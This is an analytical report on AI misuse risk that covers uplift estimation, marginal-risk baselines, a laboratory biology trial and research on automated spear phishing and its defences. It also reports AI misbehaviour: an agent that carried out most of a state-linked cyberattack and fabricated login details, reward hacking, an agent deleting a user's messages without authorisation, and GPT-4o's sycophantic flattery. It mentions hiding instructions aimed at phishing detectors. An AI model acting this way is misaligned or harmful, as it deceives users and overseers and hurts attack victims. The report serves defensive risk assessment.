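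A claim that a model gives "no meaningful uplift" therefore means little unless it specifies the actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares how twelve developers describe malicious actors in their safety policies. Magic, a small developer, names a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe any. Two companies could test the same model and correctly reach opposite conclusions about uplift because they had different actors in mind.

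### A plan with five steps

Most serious crimes take several steps, and failure at any of them can end the attempt. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The table shows what happens when a model makes some of the steps more likely to succeed, and compares this plan with one in which a single step is much harder than the rest.

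| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| All five at 50% | 3.1% |
| One at 90%, four at 50% | 5.6% |
| All five at 70% | 16.8% |
| One at 5%, four at 90% | 3.3% |
| One at 5%, four at 100% | 5.0% |
| One at 50%, four at 90% | 32.8% |

A large improvement at one step doesn't help much if the other four stay the same. Even a model that made that step certain could only double the overall chance of success, while a moderate improvement at every step would raise it more than fivefold.

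The lower half of the table shows the effect of a bottleneck. The actor in the fourth row is good at every step but one, yet his overall chance of success is about the same as the first-row actor's. A model that perfects his four easy steps raises that chance only to 5%. A model that helps only with the hard step, raising his chance there to 50%, gives him a one-in-three chance overall. Modest help with the bottleneck can therefore add more uplift than excellent help with every other step. The bottleneck depends on the actor. A novice may lack knowledge, while a trained chemist may lack materials or money.

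Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If a model has raised the chance of success at each of the five steps to 70%, a defence that cuts one of them to 10% lowers the overall chance to 2.4%, which is less than it was without the model.

The number of attempts also matters. An actor with a 3.1% chance per attempt who tries 20 times has about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent and nobody catches him in between. This is a realistic worry for online fraud, where another attempt takes almost no time or money, but less so for a project that takes months in a laboratory.

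*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This matters when comparing novices with experts. An expert with a 90% chance at each step succeeds 59% of the time, and raising every step to 95% increases that to 77%. This gain of 18 percentage points is larger than the 14 points the novice gained by going from 50% to 70% at each step, although the novice's chance grew more than fivefold and the expert's by less than a third. But there are usually many more novices than experts, so an assessor also has to estimate how many people of each kind would try.

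In practice, estimating the probabilities is harder than multiplying them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure for estimating each part of a scenario first without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then with language models. The difference is the added risk. Rare crimes have little history to draw on, so the first estimates may be nearly as uncertain as the second.

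### From one actor to society

Uplift concerns what one actor can do. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds for everyone, beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible. It depends on uplift, on how many people would use the model for harm, and on how well their targets can defend themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk. The paper is about open-weight models, but the steps suit any model. One of its worked examples, faked sexual images of real people, concerns image generators rather than language models but still shows how the method works.

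1. Name the threat and the actors. Here they are individuals or online groups who make such images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across them.
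4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk. People can fine-tune open models to depict a specific person, and others with no editing skill can then use the result. Several incidents had already done clear harm.
5. Ask how easily new defences could meet the added risk. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can withdraw them, but platforms and the police can act against the fine-tuned versions and the images.
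6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, the images may move to small or encrypted platforms if the large ones remove them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They concluded the opposite about automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the new models as well. They reached this second conclusion in February 2024, assuming that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the conclusion needs checking again.

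The paper applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of malicious use and found six incomplete. That didn't make the six wrong, but none showed on its own that open models had increased the risk. For example, a study may show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without examining whether the same information is already on the internet.

The framework covers only part of the decision to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of release and can't account for risks nobody has thought of yet.

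### Small increases that add up

The main objection to marginal risk concerns what a new model is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. If every developer uses the post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if each release raises the risk by 5% over the one before it, the risk almost doubles after 14 releases.

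*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, referred to competitors' models in some way. A developer might, for example, relax its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues warn that risk could build up slowly without anyone noticing, and that competition could let the least careful company set the standard for the rest. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month add 10% a month between them.

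The sum overstates the danger when several models could cause the same harm and that harm can happen only once. If either of two systems would have caused a catastrophe, the second adds little. The blog post includes this qualification in a footnote. It doesn't apply to harms that can be repeated, such as fraud, because two models that help fraudsters can produce two sets of victims.

Companies have a more practical reply, which is that their own safeguards achieve little if a criminal can use a rival's model. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable, but point out that it holds only if criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third unlikely to hold. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to weaken its safeguards in response to a rival only if it had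 rigorously confirmed what the rival had done, judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. These are sensible conditions, but the company itself decides whether it has met them, with limited information about its rival's model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that a fixed historical baseline, though clear and consistent, could hold back a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards. This is an argument about competition and doesn't show that a moving baseline measures risk correctly. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still use several different baselines, which makes their claims hard to compare.

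Uplift is still a valid idea, even though the objection is right that baselines move. What a burglar could learn from a library book still matters when judging what a chatbot adds. Reporting two comparisons addresses the problem, one with the tools available before modern AI and one with the best models already on the market. The first shows the accumulated risk, and the second shows how much a particular release adds to it.

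### The laboratory trial

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people, withhold it from similar people, and compare the results. Hong and colleagues did this for laboratory biology in the largest published trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. Laboratories commonly use this virus to carry genes into cells.

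The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, without technical help from staff. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

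The main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

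Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have been anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help, with about an 85% probability that they helped. People with models also tended to get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

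A 1.42-fold gain is almost the same as the one in the third row of the table, where raising the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70% raised the overall chance more than fivefold. The trial showed no sign of gains multiplying across steps in this way. Its estimate for completing all three core tasks was a 1.32-fold gain, with a similarly wide interval. Part of the reason may be that real steps aren't independent, since a careful worker is likely to do well at several of them.

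The null result is weak evidence that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. Even if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. However, the upper end of the interval suggests that models of that generation did not make novices three or four times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task.

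The participants' experience suggests why. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and the novices couldn't reliably spot the errors. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped.

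Written tests gave a contrasting result. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on written biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. Some of the models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The two results are compatible if lack of knowledge was not what limited participants in the laboratory. A model can quickly supply missing knowledge, but people still have to do the manual work of keeping cells alive.

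The trial doesn't show what a determined group could do today. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back. The participants were volunteers with four hours of training in using the models, and they weren't attempting an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the task easier in that respect than it would be for a real actor. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

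### What companies report about real attackers

Threat reports describe how actual criminals and spies use AI. Bengio and colleagues found that companies' security analyses show malicious actors and government-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations. AI-generated content also appears in scams, fraud and blackmail. These harms are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common or severe they are remain limited.

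*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes the best-known case. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The model also fabricated some results, including login details that didn't work. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. In the same month, Google's threat intelligence team reported malicious software that sends requests to a language model while it runs, though some of it was still experimental.

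Reports like these show that real groups are willing to use models against real targets and that an agent can carry out much of an attack, neither of which a trial with laboratory volunteers can show. They are also much more current, since a trial takes months to run and more months to publish.

They are poor evidence of uplift, however. The 80 to 90% figure is the model's share of the work, but uplift depends on what the group would have done without the model. A state-sponsored group has skilled staff and other tools. It might have attacked the same 30 organisations more slowly, or managed only five. The report has no comparison group, so we can't tell which.

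These reports also cover only the activity that a company detected on its own service, so they may leave out successful attackers and anyone who used an open-weight model on their own computer. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches those who abuse them. Anthropic's account may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check most of it.

The evidence suggests that uplift is larger for tasks done entirely on a computer than for tasks that also need manual work, equipment and materials. An agent can easily read code, run it and try again, while laboratory work also requires physical skills such as keeping a cell culture clean. But the evidence for the two kinds of task comes from different actors, novices in one case and a skilled group in the other, so a good trial of either could change this conclusion.

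### Where someone can interrupt it

The provider of a closed model can act at several points to prevent misuse. Refusals stop plainly harmful requests, but many requests are ambiguous. Kapoor and colleagues point out that looking for flaws in software isn't necessarily malicious, because the people who repair software do it too. Refusing all such requests would therefore fail honest users, while accepting them all would help attackers.

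A provider can ease this problem by reserving its most dangerous capabilities for customers whose identity and purpose it has verified, so that a hospital's security team gets help that an anonymous account doesn't. Zhang gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company kept from the general public over cybersecurity concerns. This protection depends on how well the provider screens its customers, though, and a criminal may steal a trusted customer's account.

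Monitoring can catch misuse that refusals miss because it covers many requests over time. A single question about a company's network may be innocent, but 500 such questions about 30 companies in one night probably aren't. A provider that sees this pattern can ban the account and warn the targets. In the espionage case, Anthropic's bans ended the group's access, but only after the group had broken into some of the organisations. Bans also do little against someone who can easily open another account.

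Developers usually decide how much of this protection to apply by testing the model before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares twelve companies' policies and finds that they set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which new safeguards become necessary. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That was a cautious response to uncertain evidence, such as the laboratory trial's result, which had a wide interval.

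Defences at the target don't depend on the model's provider, so they also work against open-weight models. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and a company that repairs a flaw in its software closes it to every attacker. A bank that delays unusual payments gives a customer time to reconsider. The people who pay for these defences had no part in building the model, and a small charity or a village clinic may not be able to afford them.

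## Automated phishing: measured effects and changed costs

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank, an employer or a delivery company, to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person with details such as a colleague's name or a current project. Writing these messages is one of the few malicious uses of language models that researchers have tested on thousands of people, with hand-written messages for comparison.

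Spear phishing, which uses messages tailored to the target, makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches, according to a Barracuda Networks estimate cited in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). Barracuda sells email security, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

Tailored phishing messages were rare because each one required new research on its recipient, whereas a criminal can write one generic message and send it to ten million people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves doing the research and writing by hand for four people. It took about 34 minutes per person, which is slow enough that an attacker has to choose targets carefully.

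### The evidence up to 2024

OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, listed phishing among the harmful activities that better text generation could make easier, because many such activities depend on people to write convincing text. This was a prediction, and the paper did not include a phishing experiment.

Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write tailored messages to more than 600 British members of parliament, at a fraction of a cent each. He never sent them, so his work showed that tailoring had become cheap but not whether anyone would fall for the messages. Hazell also cited the security company Darktrace, which saw new kinds of social engineering attacks on its customers rise by 135% between January and February 2023 and linked the rise to ChatGPT. A one-month rise soon after ChatGPT's release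 is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

Heiding and colleagues sent real phishing messages to 101 people in late 2024. They recruited the participants around universities, offered them $5 and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups of about 25. In the control group, which received a message adapted from ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for a message written by human experts, 54% for messages that software researched and wrote without help, and 56% when a person could correct the software's work. The software found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets.

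The experiment didn't compare tailored messages by people with tailored messages by machines, because the experts wrote one message for their whole group, on a theme that suited most students and researchers, while the software wrote a different one for each person. The groups were also so small that a measured click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 70%. The result is therefore weaker evidence of rapid progress than it first seemed when set against several 2023 studies, which had found that models needed human help to match skilled people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates in a journal, which can make the result look newer than it is.

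### Larger tests and older volunteers

Czybik and colleagues ran a much bigger test as part of the phishing training at a German university with 7,741 employees. They found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of them. Software generated tailored messages for 3,310 of these people, and an experienced researcher wrote messages by hand for another 100, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received one of two generic messages.

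| Message | People | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Tailored, automated | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored, written by hand | 100 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that automated tailoring almost triples the click rate, but the effect is probably smaller. Most people in the generic groups had no public information available about them, and they clicked less than others. Among the 600 people in those groups who had such information, the click rate averaged about 6%. Compared with that rate, tailoring raised clicks by roughly three-quarters. Even this comparison mixes the effect of tailoring with the effect of topic, because the generic messages were about a password and a staff survey, while the tailored ones were mostly about academic events and collaboration.

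The most important result for the threat is that a skilled person still did far better than the software, at 24.2% against 10.0%. The software ran on fairly small open-weight models, though, and Czybik and colleagues think stronger ones would narrow the gap. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every rate in the table.

People with more public information online weren't easier to deceive. The third of targets with the most information clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with more than 12% for the other two-thirds. Messages based on longer profiles included fewer specific details from those profiles.

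Older people are a particular worry because they lose so much to fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to send model-written messages to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked at least once. The volunteers received 268 messages in total, so only about 4.5% of the messages worked. The Reuters account, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), misleadingly compares the 11% of people who clicked with the 5.8% of messages that deceived an employee in test campaigns by customers of the security company Proofpoint.

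The study had no comparison group, so its results don't establish that the messages were weaker than ordinary ones. Retired volunteers and company employees may behave quite differently. Reporters chose nine messages that seemed most likely to deceive, which probably raised the rate, but the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within a few days, which probably lowered it.

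Researchers can study phishing without deceiving targets by asking people for their reactions to the messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that readers found automated, tailored messages realistic and not very suspicious. That fits the university test, but people's opinions of an email in a study are a poor guide to how they handle one when they are busy.

### The break-even response rate

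Suppose a message costs *c* to write and send, a share *r* of messages gets the sender money, and each success brings in *v* on average. The expected return per message is *r* × *v* − *c*, so the break-even response rate is *c*/*v*.

The numbers in the next table are invented. A tailored message costs $10 by hand and $0.05 with a model, and one message in 1,000 succeeds either way.

| Average gain per success | Break-even rate, by hand | Break-even rate, with a model | Return per message, by hand | Return per message, with a model |
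|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | $40.00 | $49.95 |
| $1,000 | 1% | 0.005% | −$9.00 | $0.95 |
| $100 | 10% | 0.05% | −$9.90 | $0.05 |

The richest target was already worth the effort without the model. The other two change from a loss to a profit, although the messages are no more convincing than before, because the smallest gain that makes a message worth sending, *c*/*r*, falls from $10,000 to $50. Hazell similarly argued in 2023 that wealth and power are so unevenly spread that someone with an expensive method concentrates on the few people at the top, while a cheap method makes many more people worth targeting.

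A fraudster may prefer a model that writes worse messages than he does, because each click can cost him less. In the German test, the automated messages cost less than $0.03 each, or about $0.30 per click. The seven minutes spent on each hand-written message would cost $0.64 at the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use. That comes to about $2.60 per click, or nearly $17 at average American pay. Someone who wants to deceive one particular person would still do better to write the message by hand.

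Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when it targets large audiences. They assumed an average gain of $136 per victim. They had no good data on how often a click leads to a theft, so they borrowed the rates at which clicks become sales in legitimate marketing, from 0.6% to 7.9%. Including about $16,000 in labor to build the software, a fraudster on Russian wages would need to target about 2,900 people to break even at the highest rate and 54,000 at the lowest.

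The study's comparison with human experts is less convincing. It counts half an hour of work for every expert message, although everyone in the expert group received the same message. If we spread that half hour over 25 people, the expert earns about $80 an hour at the study's middle rate and Russian wages, compared with $95 for the software. Automation has a large advantage only when the targets are too varied for one message to suit them all, as they would be in a campaign against thousands of strangers.

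The estimates also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. Models may reduce that time too. Three former forced labourers at scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write believable answers to victims' questions. Their accounts don't show how much more the compounds earned as a result.

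### From a click to a loss

These experiments measured nothing after the click, but theft usually requires further steps. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a click alone often does not compromise a system, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. The victim usually also has to enter a password or card number, and then a bank has to approve the payment. One of the California volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had previously given his card details to a real fraudster for a fake delivery charge, but his bank blocked the $200 payment.

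The later steps can be worked through like the five-step plan in the section on tool uplift. Suppose a fraudster sends 10,000 tailored messages at $0.03 each. Filters stop half of them, 10% of the people who receive the rest click, and 10% of those enter their details. Sign-in and payment checks then stop nine attempts in ten. Only the cost and the click rate come from the German test, and the other figures are guesses for illustration. Despite the 10% click rate, only five of the 10,000 messages, or 0.05%, lead to a theft. The campaign costs $300, so it is profitable if the average theft brings in more than $60. At such a low cost per message, fraud may remain profitable even when defences stop almost every attempt.

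The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received more than a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) drew 191,561 complaints, more than any other type of crime, but they were not on IC3's list of the ten types with the largest losses, the smallest of which was $282 million.

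Phishing is still a significant problem because it often leads to another crime. If a fake email leads an accounts clerk to pay a fraudster, the loss may be recorded under business email compromise, which cost $3 billion. The FBI has warned that chatbots can quickly write official-sounding company emails, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). It is unknown how many of those losses began with a chatbot-written email.

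The trend in complaints is also hard to interpret. Heiding and colleagues report that the FBI counted around 300,000 phishing complaints in 2023. The 2025 figure is about a third lower, even though models improved greatly in between. Yet Reuters reported that phishing complaints from Americans aged 60 and over rose more than eightfold in 2024. Changes in how victims or the FBI label complaints may explain part of both the fall and the rise, so neither is good evidence about AI.

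For the first time, the FBI's 2025 report also counted complaints involving AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about 4% of all reported losses. The count includes cloned voices and fake videos, so it overstates the role of written messages. It also misses victims who never realised a model wrote the email that deceived them, and a well-written email gives them little reason to suspect it.

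Americans aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion in 2025, about 60% more than in 2024, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Investment, cryptocurrency, technical support and romance scams caused the largest losses. All of these scams existed before language models, and it isn't possible to tell from the totals how much AI added.

Banks see phishing attempts that never reach the crime figures. Lawrence Zelvin, head of the cyberfraud unit at the North American bank BMO, told Reuters that the bank blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees every month. He is convinced that criminals now use AI to work faster and with more sophistication. He is well placed to notice a change, but a count of blocked emails doesn't show who or what wrote them. The evidence that AI makes tailored phishing cheaper is therefore much stronger than the evidence that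 it has increased total losses, an effect no one has managed to measure.

### Filters, tags and sign-in

Many email filters look for messages that resemble known attacks, a method that is much weaker when a model writes a new, fluent message for each recipient. In the German test, the researchers arranged for the university's filter to let their messages through. When they exposed the messages to the filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949. However, the messages reused the same sender names, a clue that doesn't depend on the quality of the writing, and Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have used it to spot the campaign.

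Language models can also detect phishing. When Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones, it flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, and an office worker who gets 50 genuine emails a day would soon switch off a filter that blocked even two of them. The model also caught only 81% of the everyday phishing emails in the set, a lower rate than for the expert ones. Heiding and Lermen point out that attackers can test their messages against the same detectors before sending them. Attackers may also try to hide instructions to the detector in the email.

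*Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers train open-weight models, before release, to include a tag whenever they write phishing content. The tag is meant to be hard for the user to notice and to survive further training by someone who wants to remove it. Email services could then search for the tag, which takes far less computing than having a language model read every message. In tests on three open-weight models, the paper reports detection accuracy of over 90%, though it also gives a figure of 85% for what it calls implicit tags.

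Tagging would help only if most developers did it. Criminals can keep using older models that don't add tags, which nobody can recall. A phishing message may also have the same wording as an honest one and differ only in the sender's intention, so a model may be unable to detect when a tag is needed. Laboratory accuracy is therefore an upper limit on what the method could achieve in real inboxes.

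Sign-in protections can still block an attacker after someone has been deceived. Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, so a stolen password alone doesn't open the account. But people can be tricked into typing a code from a text message into a fake website, just as they can with a password. A passkey or physical security key works only at the website address where the user registered it, so a fake site at another address gets nothing usable. Czybik and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication for all critical services, but they didn't measure how many thefts it would have prevented among the people who clicked.

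They also recommend limiting what each account can reach, so that one stolen password doesn't expose a whole organisation. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of them work, says organisations should assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts. Training may help a little. The university's two training campaigns in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, compared with 4.1% for a similar hand-written message in the later test. But the later rate may be lower because employees were on holiday, and one in ten still clicked on a tailored message despite the training.

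None of this protects someone who signs in to his bank and sends the money himself, as victims of investment and romance scams often do. The remaining safeguard is a check on the payment, such as a delay or a call from the bank, which must catch unusual transfers even when the customer wants to make them.

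## Malfunction: when the model or its safety features fail

A chatbot that writes a phishing email may be both helping a criminal and malfunctioning, if its provider trained it to refuse. A system can also fail to behave as its makers specified when no criminal is involved. In the best-documented cases, the people using the system were ordinary customers or the developer's own staff.

### What the makers specified

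It is hard to test a chatbot for malfunctions because nobody has written down most of what it should do. OpenAI publishes a rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, but people ask for far more than any rulebook could anticipate. Developers therefore rely on training that favours high-scoring answers. The scoring acts as a second specification, which may not match what the developers wanted.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game in which it scored points by collecting targets. It collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident adds that reward hacking is hard to separate from good problem-solving in training, because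 developers often want a clever shortcut.

Sometimes the written rule itself is in dispute. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer who died in February 2026. They allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her epilepsy medicine. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court when the article was published.

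If the family is right about the rule, the model may have behaved as its makers specified. The case would then be a design fault rather than a malfunction, or an unsuitable deployment if nobody had shown that the product was fit to advise on medicines. This affects the remedy, because testing whether the model follows the rule won't show whether the rule is adequate.

If the rules don't cover a behaviour, a reasonable test is whether the makers would have said beforehand that they wanted it. If they quickly withdrew the product, that is good evidence that they didn't. But this test lets the makers judge themselves, and a company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason to blame the user. The company's statements about its product from before the harm therefore deserve more weight than its lawyers' later arguments.

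### Wrong output, failed safeguards and unauthorised actions

The power company's billing assistant could malfunction in three ways. It could give a wrong output, such as a discount that doesn't exist. Its safety features could fail, so that it answers a report of a fallen power line with tariff information. Or it could take an action nobody authorised, such as changing a customer's payment date when she had only asked what the date was.

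Invented facts are malfunctions if the provider specified that the model should answer correctly, though security consultants often treat them as a known limitation to plan around. OpenAI, for example, lists correctness among the things it scores in training. Invented facts can hinder a criminal, as when the model in the Chinese espionage case produced login details that didn't work. They usually do harm only when someone believes them and acts on them, which people often do.

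Developers reduce fabrication by giving the model documents to answer from, but those documents can cause other problems. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that a cited document may lend authority to a claim its text doesn't support, or carry hidden instructions into the system. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, but it makes a good case for checking whether fixing one part of a system has weakened another.

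A failed safety feature may do no harm for months, because it matters only in dangerous situations. ChatGPT Health, for example, showed its crisis-line banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts, a failure that a user asking about a sore throat would never have noticed.

An unauthorised action is harder to catch in time than a false statement because it can do harm without first misleading anyone. When an agent tries to delete a person's messages, as the Meta employee's did, it may finish before she notices.

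### How layers of protection fail together

Providers usually combine several safety features, so that one can catch what another misses. Each can fail without an attacker.

| Safety feature | What it does | How it can fail with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines a dangerous request or steers the user towards help | Later training changes the model's habits, or its refusals weaken as a conversation grows |
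| Filter | A separate program blocks dangerous input or output | The program rates the content as less serious than it is |
| Crisis handling | The system refers a person in distress to a helpline | The person's words don't look like distress |
| Monitoring | Software or staff look for dangerous patterns | Nobody switched it on for this use, or staff misjudge the alert |
| Sandbox | A closed-off environment limits what an agent can reach | A service inside it has a flaw and a connection to the outside |

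OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how crisis safeguards can miss a warning sign. A user might cheerfully tell ChatGPT that he can drive day and night because he realized he was invincible after two nights without sleep. The model might take this for play and explore the idea with him, which could reinforce it. A system that looks only for mentions of self-harm would not detect the danger.

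Suppose a chatbot has three safety features and each misses 10% of dangerous replies. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If a shared cause makes all three fail at once 2% of the time, and they work as before the other 98%, the share that gets through is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

| Arrangement | Share of dangerous replies that gets through |
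|---|---|
| Three independent features, each missing 10% | 0.10% |
| The same three, with a shared cause that defeats all of them 2% of the time | 2.10% |
| The same shared cause, with each feature improved to miss only 5% | 2.01% |
| The same shared cause, with a fourth feature that it also defeats | 2.01% |
| The same shared cause, with a fourth feature that it does not affect and that misses 10% | 0.21% |
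| Three features missing 10%, with the shared cause cut to 1% of the time | 1.10% |

Improving the three features or adding another of the same kind barely reduces the failures, because nearly all of them come from the shared cause. Adding a fourth feature that works independently cuts the total by nine-tenths, even though it is no better than the others. A developer who tests the features one at a time would correctly measure each one's 10% failure rate but miss the 2% rate at which all three fail together.

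A model and its filter can easily end up failing for the same reason. They may have learned from similar examples, so both may miss distress that someone expresses in an unusual way. Both may also judge one message at a time, in which case they would miss a problem that develops over weeks. Even bringing in another person may not help. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact, who would be notified if the user might need support. That is a valuable addition, but the contact can help only if the software first recognises the distress.

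Components that each work correctly can also produce a bad result together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot, provided by an employer, to which a worker writes that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software classifies the combination as a crisis, a third component produces an intervention plan, and her moment of stress leads to a formal report about her. Several companies may run the parts of such a system, and each usually sees only its own part.

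### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages this, so the case is a clear malfunction. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

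The company watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

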